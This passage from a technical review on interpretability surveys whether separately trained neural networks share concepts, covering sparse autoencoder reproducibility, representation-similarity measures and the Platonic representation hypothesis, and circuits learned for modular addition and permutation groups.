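Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the same layer of Pythia-160M, each with 32,768 features, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in another SAE responded to short pieces of longer words. A single SAE can therefore miss an interpretable feature.

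Any study that reports a mismatch between two models' features also needs to compare SAEs trained on the same model, as Wang and colleagues' study did. If an SAE on a second model recovers 30% of the first model's features, but a retrained SAE on the first model recovers only 42%, then at most the 12-point difference is evidence about the models. Even an exact copy of the first model would have appeared to lack 58% of its features.

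### Unstable features in a stable region

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. They compared only decoder directions, again with a cutoff of 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the runs.

The unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words, and removing them barely changed the model's predictions. The individual directions of these features differed between runs, but they lay mostly in the same region of the activation space, so they weren't random.

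Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial activations with 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Twenty directions in one plane are nearly interchangeable, so each SAE could cover the plane with a different set.

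In GPT-2, some SAEs may capture the same information in a region but divide it into different features. This would be an example, within a single network, of the gap between the subset claim and discreteness. The evidence is incomplete because the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, and other causes may contribute to the instability.

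More training data makes SAE features more reproducible, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features matched by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found reproducible features.

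Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about when an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data must find the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows. It has four assumptions:

- Both SAEs have the same design and training objective.
- With enough data, the loss on the sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution.
- Training finds the best solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

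The last assumption, identifiability, is most of what one would want to prove. In the plane example, identifiability fails if several sets of directions work equally well, in which case no amount of data would make the SAEs agree.

### Why the most important features recurred least

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in many models the most important features are less likely to recur than features chosen at random. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each feature to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, between 43 and 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second SAE, on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

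The cause was massive activations, which are extreme values in a few units on a few tokens. They can depend very little on the text, but they are so large that one direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

An SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. To produce a value of 10 along it, the SAE can use one perfectly aligned feature with an activation of 10, or two features that point 60° to either side, each with an activation of 10. In the second case, each feature contributes 5 along the direction, and their sideways parts cancel. Under TopK, these solutions have the same loss as long as both stay within the limit of k features, so each seed leads to a different set. Removing one of the two features leaves the sideways part of the other uncancelled, which damages the predictions and makes the removed feature look important.

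The L1 penalty, however, is lower for the first solution, because its feature activations add up to 10, compared with 20 in the second. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

This seems to conflict with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features carry most of the information relevant to predictions. But the features that together rebuild the dominant direction make up only about 1% of the dictionary. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive relation between importance and recurrence. The problem mainly affects the very top of the ranking, where researchers often look first.

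Massive activations also distort explained variance, the usual measure of SAE quality. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, where most of the information about the text should be.

### Interpretable features in untrained networks

A feature with a clear meaning was not necessarily learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model wrote a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens would activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

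A random network still turns the word "blue" into a consistent pattern of activations, which an SAE can find. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random input vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

Features in the later layers of trained networks still responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average interpretability score doesn't reflect such differences, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

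Shared single-word features may be weak evidence of universality, because two networks could have them in common just by processing the same text, whatever they have learned. Single-word features were the best matches between Pythia and Mamba. Wang and colleagues' baseline used random features rather than an SAE trained on a random network, so it doesn't show how many of the matches depend on learning.

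Two other studies compared trained networks with random ones. Lan and colleagues found little similarity between the features of Pythia-70M and those of a randomised copy, though the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in that test were of low quality. Gerasimov and colleagues found that far fewer features recurred across seeds in a random GPT-2 than in the trained one, though the random network's features could still score highly for interpretability. Recurrence is therefore a better sign than a high interpretability score that an SAE has found something the network learned.

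### Sparsity settings that blend concepts

Recurrence doesn't guarantee that a feature is correct either. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied the setting that fixes how many features are active on an average token. They generated artificial activations from five known features, with two active on average. An SAE set to two recovered all five features, but one set to 1.8 mixed the first feature into each of the others, because the first tended to occur with them.

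Training favours this mistake because an SAE that can't use every feature present can lower its reconstruction error by mixing into a feature's direction the other features likely to be active with it. In a larger example with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit.

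The blends follow correlations in the data, so two SAEs with the same setting could learn the same wrong feature, and the match would look like confirmation. For example, if speed and temperature usually rise together, both SAEs might learn a speed feature with some temperature mixed in. Two SAEs with different settings could learn different features from networks whose features are identical.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the number of active features by measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between an SAE's decoder directions. Blended features share components, so their directions are more alike. In artificial data whose true features were at right angles, this measure was lowest at the correct number. In Gemma-2-2B, it indicated the number at which single concepts were easiest to read from a few features. By this standard, most SAEs in common use allow too few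 active features.

However, in Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, raising the limit k from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. The setting that gives the most reproducible features may therefore not give the most accurate ones.

### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy for massive activations is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. In the models with the problem, Delisle and Tan found that this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding features aligned with that direction from the ranking worked about as well. But even after the correction, only 44–68% of features in the whole dictionary recurred.

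Replacing TopK with the L1 penalty has a broader effect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, at similar sparsity on GPT-2, this change raised the share of stable features from 52% to 81% and nearly eliminated unstable ones. It also made reconstruction less accurate, lowering explained variance from 89% to 83%.

They also pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. This method is useful for building a dependable dictionary, but it can't show how common recurrence is, because it keeps only the features that recur most. Other researchers have tried tying features to patterns in the data, imposing an order on the features, and training SAEs on text the model generated.

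SAEs can agree more without getting closer to the network's own concepts. The L1 penalty makes SAEs agree partly by choosing one of several equally accurate descriptions. That choice could be a convention, like measuring every angle from north, and may not match the concepts the network uses. Researchers can check by changing a feature's activation and observing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model between "is" and "are" using five of its top-ranked features, without disturbing cases where the verb should stay the same. In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0% to 32% when they left the misleading features out of the ranking. The correction therefore helped identify features that the model uses, although most attempts still failed.

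### One dictionary for several models

Another approach avoids matching altogether by training a single dictionary on several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for three vision models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of features. During training, the encoder of one model, i, turns its activations into feature activations zᵢ. The decoders of all the models, j, must then rebuild their own models' activations for the same image:

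L = Σⱼ ‖xⱼ − Dⱼzᵢ‖², where Dⱼ is the dictionary of directions for model j.

If feature activations computed from one model can rebuild the other models' activations on new images, the models must have a good deal of information in common. Joint training can't add information that a model lacks, so feature activations computed from that model would fail to rebuild the others' activations.

A joint dictionary can impose a common way of dividing two models' information into features. Suppose a linear map A turns the activations of one model into those of the other, so x₂ = Ax₁. If a dictionary D reconstructs the first model's activations exactly, as x₁ = Dz, then x₂ = (AD)z. The second model has an equally exact dictionary, AD, with the same feature activations z. This is true for any such D, including one that training with another seed would not have produced. The existence of a joint dictionary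 therefore doesn't show that either model uses the dictionary's features as units.

The loss also favours shared features over private ones. A feature that only one model has takes up one of the dictionary's limited places without helping to reconstruct the other models' activations, so a joint dictionary may leave it out. The proportion of shared features in such a dictionary is therefore not an estimate of the proportion of concepts the models share.

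Crosscoders, a related kind of joint dictionary, can make the opposite error. Wang and colleagues warn that a crosscoder may list two separate model-specific features when both models represent the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples.

Joint dictionaries depend on the seed as well. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, and only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred when the seed changed. Removing the dominant direction from both inputs raised the share to between 83% and 93%. To show that a joint feature is a concept both models use, researchers would still have to change it in each model separately and check that the two models' behaviour changes in the same way.

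## Similarity of whole representations: the Platonic hypothesis and its recalibration

Researchers who match neurons or features have to decide which part of one network to compare with which part of another. They can avoid this by comparing how two networks arrange the same inputs. A network's representation of an input is the full list of activations in some layer. Two networks arrange inputs alike if the inputs whose representations are close together in one network also have representations that are close together in the other.

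In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used comparisons of this kind to argue for a strong form of universality. They proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. This model represents how likely events in the world are to occur together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the events that produce them correspond to the world outside.

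### Two measures on five items

Suppose a vision model looks at five pictures and a language model reads their captions, and each model places the five items on a line:

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest item in vision model | Nearest item in language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | Cat | Cat |
| Horse | 3 | 5 | Dog | Tractor |
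| Tractor | 7 | 6 | Car | Horse |
| Car | 8 | 10 | Tractor | Tractor |

The vision model puts the horse with the other animals, and the language model puts it next to the tractor, perhaps because both words appear in texts about farms. The models agree on the nearest neighbour of three items out of five, so their neighbour overlap is 0.6. If we count each item's two nearest neighbours, nine out of ten agree and the overlap is 0.9. Random pairing of pictures and captions would give an average of 0.25 with one neighbour and 0.5 with two. The number of neighbours, k, therefore has a large effect on the score. Huh and colleagues mostly used k = 10 with about 1,000 items.

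The other common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, one makes a table K whose entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the activations for inputs i and j, then shifts the entries so that every row and column averages zero. For two such tables, K and L,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²), where the sums run over all pairs of inputs.

This is roughly the correlation between the two networks' tables of similarities, so it depends on the distances between all pairs of items, including very dissimilar ones. In the example it is 0.89.

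### The evidence and argument of 2024

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than models that did badly. They then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more often the captions it represented similarly belonged to pictures that a vision model also represented similarly. The match was also closer when the captions were more detailed.

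The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16, so fewer than two of ten neighbours agreed. Random pairing would give about 0.01, so the models clearly had something in common, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They chose neighbour overlap partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend.

They suggested three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events. In this world, a network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. The best such network gives observations a and b a dot product of

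log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If two events occur together twice as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 2. It is the same for photographs of the events and for sentences about them, provided that each event has exactly one photograph and one sentence. The two networks then have the same table of similarities, apart from a constant.

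The argument depends mainly on this proviso. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the tables are identical because the argument assumes a one-to-one match between events and observations in every medium. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues give that example themselves, and suggest that when inputs carry different information, the amount they share should limit the agreement. Bangachev and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to approach. The identifiability theorems avoid this question because they compare models with each other instead of with reality.

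### How width and depth inflate a score

A trend towards greater similarity in larger models could also come from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two ways this happens.

The first is width, the number of units in a layer. With many dimensions and few inputs, two unrelated representations share some structure by chance. If one shuffles the pairing of n inputs, the average CKA is

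√(d₁d₂) / (n − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the two representations vary. With 1,024 inputs and 512 effective dimensions in each network, this is about 0.5, although the shuffled pairs have nothing to do with each other. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) however wide the networks are.

The second is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 pairs and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the highest score tends to be higher for the deeper networks by chance alone.

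To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest. After many shuffles, they take a threshold t that only about 5% of the shuffled maxima exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed maximum − t) / (1 − t), or zero if the observed maximum is below t.

They applied this to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as the original study. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models matched in which items were neighbours but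 not in how close those neighbours were.

Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks with the same overall arrangement of representations would also have the same local neighbourhoods.

### When the correction reverses the trend

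Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself can remove a global trend. The threshold t tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, usually the one with the most effective dimensions. The observed maximum may come from a different layer, so the correction can subtract a chance level largely unrelated to the score it corrects.

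For example, suppose a small model has a maximum CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a maximum of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the larger model now appears less similar. Neighbour overlap is largely unaffected by this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and maximum CKA with vision models:

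| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the language model, the calibrated trend had the same sign as before in all four families. Trends also persisted for a version of CKA whose chance level is zero at every layer.

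The loss of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against global convergence, but these results aren't strong evidence for it either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depend on whether extreme activations are clipped. When Shi and colleagues clipped them, as the original study did, the correlation with size at the middle layers of BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. Without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. So a preprocessing choice that few readers of a similarity score would notice can reverse even the neighbour trend, which survived calibration.

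### Shared links and shared distances

Local and global measures differ in two ways at once. Neighbour overlap uses only nearby items and ignores distances once it has identified the neighbours, while CKA uses all items and depends on the size of their similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two differences.

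As a global measure that ignores distances, they compared minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. In the five-item example, both models have the same tree, which runs from cat to dog to horse to tractor to car. The tree overlap is therefore 1, even though the distance between horse and dog differs between the models.

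Across the 204 pairs of models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, even after calibration. You et al. then put link lengths in the two models on a common scale and gave less credit to a shared link if its length differed between them. At a moderate setting, a 10% difference in length reduced the credit for a link to about 0.39. The average score at this setting fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. The trend with model size weakened as the requirement became stricter. They concluded that models converge on which items are linked, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

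The local half of this conclusion is better supported than the global half. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the tree links that vision and language models shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance, but there is no established trend with size.

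The disagreement about distances seems to go beyond one model stretching long distances more than the other, which would leave their order unchanged. Shi and colleagues checked this by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with an increasing curve of any shape. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line.

### Neighbours in a larger set of pictures

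A nearest neighbour in a small set may not be very similar. Among 1,024 pictures, a picture of a car may have only one other car to match, and it will be the nearest neighbour in both models. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million captioned pictures. In the larger set, the vision model's nearest neighbour could be a car in the same pose, while the language model's was a caption about the same make of car. With k = 10, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so agreement was still possible in the larger set.

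The overlap stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the items as the set grew. Shi and colleagues cite this as a reason to treat the collapse as at least partly a change of scale, since ten neighbours among millions cover a much smaller region than ten among a thousand. The change of scale explains why the score falls, but it doesn't restore the stronger claim, because two models with the same representation would agree at every scale, whereas vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories.

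Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the 2024 trend held for newer language models. Models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer had neighbours more similar to the vision model's. The trend partly continued on two older tests, of next-word prediction and common sense, but recent models have little room left to improve on these.

Longer captions raised the agreement, but it levelled off between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models. Missing detail in the captions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

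### Untrained networks can be more alike

Shuffling shows what score to expect from unrelated representations, but not how much of the similarity came from learning. To address this, *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 trained language models with untrained versions that had random weights, using 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 against 0.435.

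This similarity can come just from processing the same text, as can the single-word features that sparse autoencoders find in random networks. Shuffling the problems removes both this similarity and any learned similarity, so a score far above the shuffled baseline doesn't by itself show that the networks learned anything in common.

So a raw CKA of 0.6, or even 0.86, is not by itself evidence of concept universality between language models. Subtracting the untrained score doesn't isolate the learned part either, since the result here would be negative. Training may replace similarity that comes from architecture with a smaller similarity that comes from shared concepts, and a single number doesn't distinguish the two. The average also combines layers with very different scores. Usama and Chang found a CKA of 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the model would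 answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after.

The result applies less directly to comparisons between vision and language models, because a picture and its caption share no wording or pixels that two random networks could preserve. The modest agreement between vision and language models is therefore better evidence of shared learning than a much higher score between two language models.

### What a score implies about one concept

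CKA and neighbour overlap cannot test discreteness, because even a perfect score doesn't show that two networks divide information into the same concepts. Both measures equal 1 when one representation is a rotation of the other, and a rotation can turn separate coordinates for speed and temperature into blends of the two.

A low score doesn't show that a concept is missing, either. Suppose two networks each have ten independent features of equal variance and share only one of them, speed. With many inputs, their CKA is 0.1, even though their speed features match perfectly. Conversely, suppose both networks share one feature with a variance of 10, and only the first also has a speed feature, with a variance of 1. Their CKA is about 0.995, although the second network has no information about speed. The massive activations that confound sparse autoencoders could have the same effect, since a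 few extreme values can dominate the similarities between inputs.

It is also unclear what a matching state represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. An internal state might occur when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. Correlation alone cannot settle whether the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or represents "dog or horse in poor light" and is always right. Two networks could share the state and its errors, and both interpretations would still be possible.

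Landau and Keren suggest that the answer depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state. If later layers use it to predict barking, for example, that is some reason to call it a concept of dogs.

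## Networks trained on group arithmetic: universality where the mathematics is known

For networks that learn group arithmetic, researchers have a complete list of the concepts the networks might use, because mathematicians worked out the structure of these problems long ago. The networks are also small enough to reverse-engineer. When two vision or language models fail to match, researchers have no such list to check the result against.

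The simplest example is modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1. The numbers 0 to 11 with this operation form a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member of the same set. The rule must give the same result however a longer combination is bracketed, one member (here 0) must leave the others unchanged, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, called S₅. Combining two reorderings means doing one after the other, and the result can depend on which comes first.

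### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network first memorised these sums and only much later learned to solve the others, so it must have found a general method.

The method is to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, the position of 1. Steps of 150° also work. Then 10 is at 60° and 3 is at 90°, and they add up to 150°, which is again the position of 1. The frequency k is the number of full turns that twelve steps make, which is 1 in the first case and 5 in the second.

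The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113.

The network then gives each possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of the terms cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), one for each frequency k it uses. Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. A single frequency could leave near-ties. With k = 1 alone, for example, the number next to the correct answer scores 0.998. The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which, if weighted equally, give the correct answer a score of 5 and the next number about −2.

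A weighted sum of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%.

### A list of possible solutions

Addition modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, so there are almost four million ways to choose five. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) investigated whether separately trained networks learn the same set, and extended the question to other groups.

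They used representation theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. The rotations of a clock hand are one example. An irreducible representation doesn't split into smaller ones, and every finite group has finitely many. Apart from the trivial one, which assigns the number 1 to everything, S₅ has six, with matrices of size 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The smallest, called the sign, is +1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

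Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, as it is when c = ab. Adding angles is a special case of this method.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two designs on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and 50 networks of one design on S₅. In every group, a few irreducible representations accounted for nearly all of the weights that encode the inputs and outputs, but which ones the networks learned varied with the seed. Most of the S₅ networks learned the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation. Some learned others, though none learned the six-dimensional one. The number of representations and the order in which they appeared during training also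 varied, although lower-dimensional ones usually came first. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports weak but not strong universality.

This result fits both the subset claim and discreteness, since the networks use items from one list and most of their neurons specialise in a single item. In the S₅ network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, 7 neurons used the sign representation, 119 used the standard representation and 2 were inactive. However, two networks can use different items from the list.

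For addition modulo a prime, some of this variation is unavoidable. Doubling every number preserves all the sums but makes a network with frequency 14 behave like one with frequency 28. The full addition table therefore gives no reason to prefer one frequency over another. The representations of S₅ are not interchangeable in this way, so the preference for the standard representation needs an explanation.

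### Matrices or cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on S₅ and S₆, the groups of reorderings of five and six objects, and came to a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign of a reordering, which is a single number. Instead, the neurons sort reorderings into cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one.

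For example, suppose a neuron detects whether two reorderings of five objects, done in turn, move the object in place 1 to place 5. The first reordering moves it to place j, and the second moves the object in place i to place 5, so it ends up in place 5 exactly when i = j. The neuron can check this by adding a number that takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 as j goes from 1 to 5 to one that takes the values −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 as i does. The sum is zero only when i = j. The 24 reorderings with the same j form a coset, as do the 24 with the same i. There are 25 pairs of starting and final places, and checking all of them identifies the combined reordering.

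These neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so each one misses about half of the mismatches, and the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to catch the rest. If this account is right, making the neurons output the absolute value of their input should lower the loss. Stander and colleagues made this change in trained networks and the loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

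Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed how the two accounts fit together. The standard representation of S₅ acts on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each reordering permutes these vectors. The weights measure how far one of the moved vectors extends along a fixed direction. They therefore follow the representation, and they also have the same value across each coset, the set of reorderings that send the vector to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that weights have both properties only if they have this form. The earlier teams had each identified a real property of the weights, but neither property fully explained how the neurons work together.

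The new account also explains why networks learn the standard representation of S₅ more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so the standard representation needs 25 neurons and the other needs 100. How often networks learn each representation of S₅ follows the size of these sets rather than the size of the matrices.

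Wu and colleagues then tested the account by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They built an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and calculated how far its score for the correct answer exceeds every other score. If the real network's scores differ from the idealised ones by less than this margin, the real network must also give the correct answer. If the account is wrong, the guarantee still holds but is weak.

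For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, this method guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For roughly half, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these networks departed from the account, for instance by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. The coset account alone gave no useful guarantee for any network, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe and got qualitatively similar results, so passing those tests was weaker evidence for the account than it had seemed.

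### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Researchers also disagreed about modular addition. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) called the method of adding angles the "clock". It multiplies cosines and sines, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, they found a different method, the "pizza", which averages the points that represent the two inputs on a circle.

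On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 10 (at 300°) and 3 (at 90°) lies in the direction of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, the position of 1. But the midpoint is only 0.26 of the way from the centre to the edge. For opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, it is the centre itself and gives no information about the answer. The score for an answer c is therefore

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

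while the clock's score has only the second factor. In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

As Zhong and colleagues increased the role of learned attention, networks switched sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. However, only 34% of their one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of their deeper ones passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers in lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

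McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are versions of one algorithm. They examined both kinds of transformer and networks without attention, with one to four layers. Most first-layer neurons followed a wave of a single frequency. When the researchers relabelled the numbers so that every wave had a frequency of 1, neurons from all three designs looked alike.

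Their proposed algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, and only one number is in both. A prime such as 113 has no exact cosets of this kind, but a neuron can still respond to a block of numbers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency. If the correct answer lies in several such blocks, each for a different frequency, their overlap can identify it.

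McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula shows that six random frequencies are enough to give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of its own score. Eight are enough for a modulus ten times larger. Networks with learned embeddings or several hidden layers showed the predicted logarithmic growth.

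A loose enough description would fit any network that adds correctly, so the value of this one depends on what it rules out. It rules out a memorised table. It also implies that one could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy, and this held across a wide range of training settings. By design, it does not distinguish between multiplying and averaging.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that difference too. They grouped the neurons by frequency and compared the shapes of each group's joint activity across hundreds of circuits. They concluded that the clock and pizza designs use equivalent geometry and the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues had relied largely on how the output scores vary with the inputs, so part of the dispute is about which differences should count as differences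 in algorithm.

### Why the choice of frequencies varies

Chance can determine which representation a neuron learns. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs, trained on a group's complete multiplication table. Using an approximation that holds while the network's outputs are small, they proved that each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation, together with its mirror image. For commutative groups, every non-trivial representation is equally likely, and a neuron converges to whichever one starts ahead. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) includes a similar result for single frequencies, in which training preserves their initial ranking.

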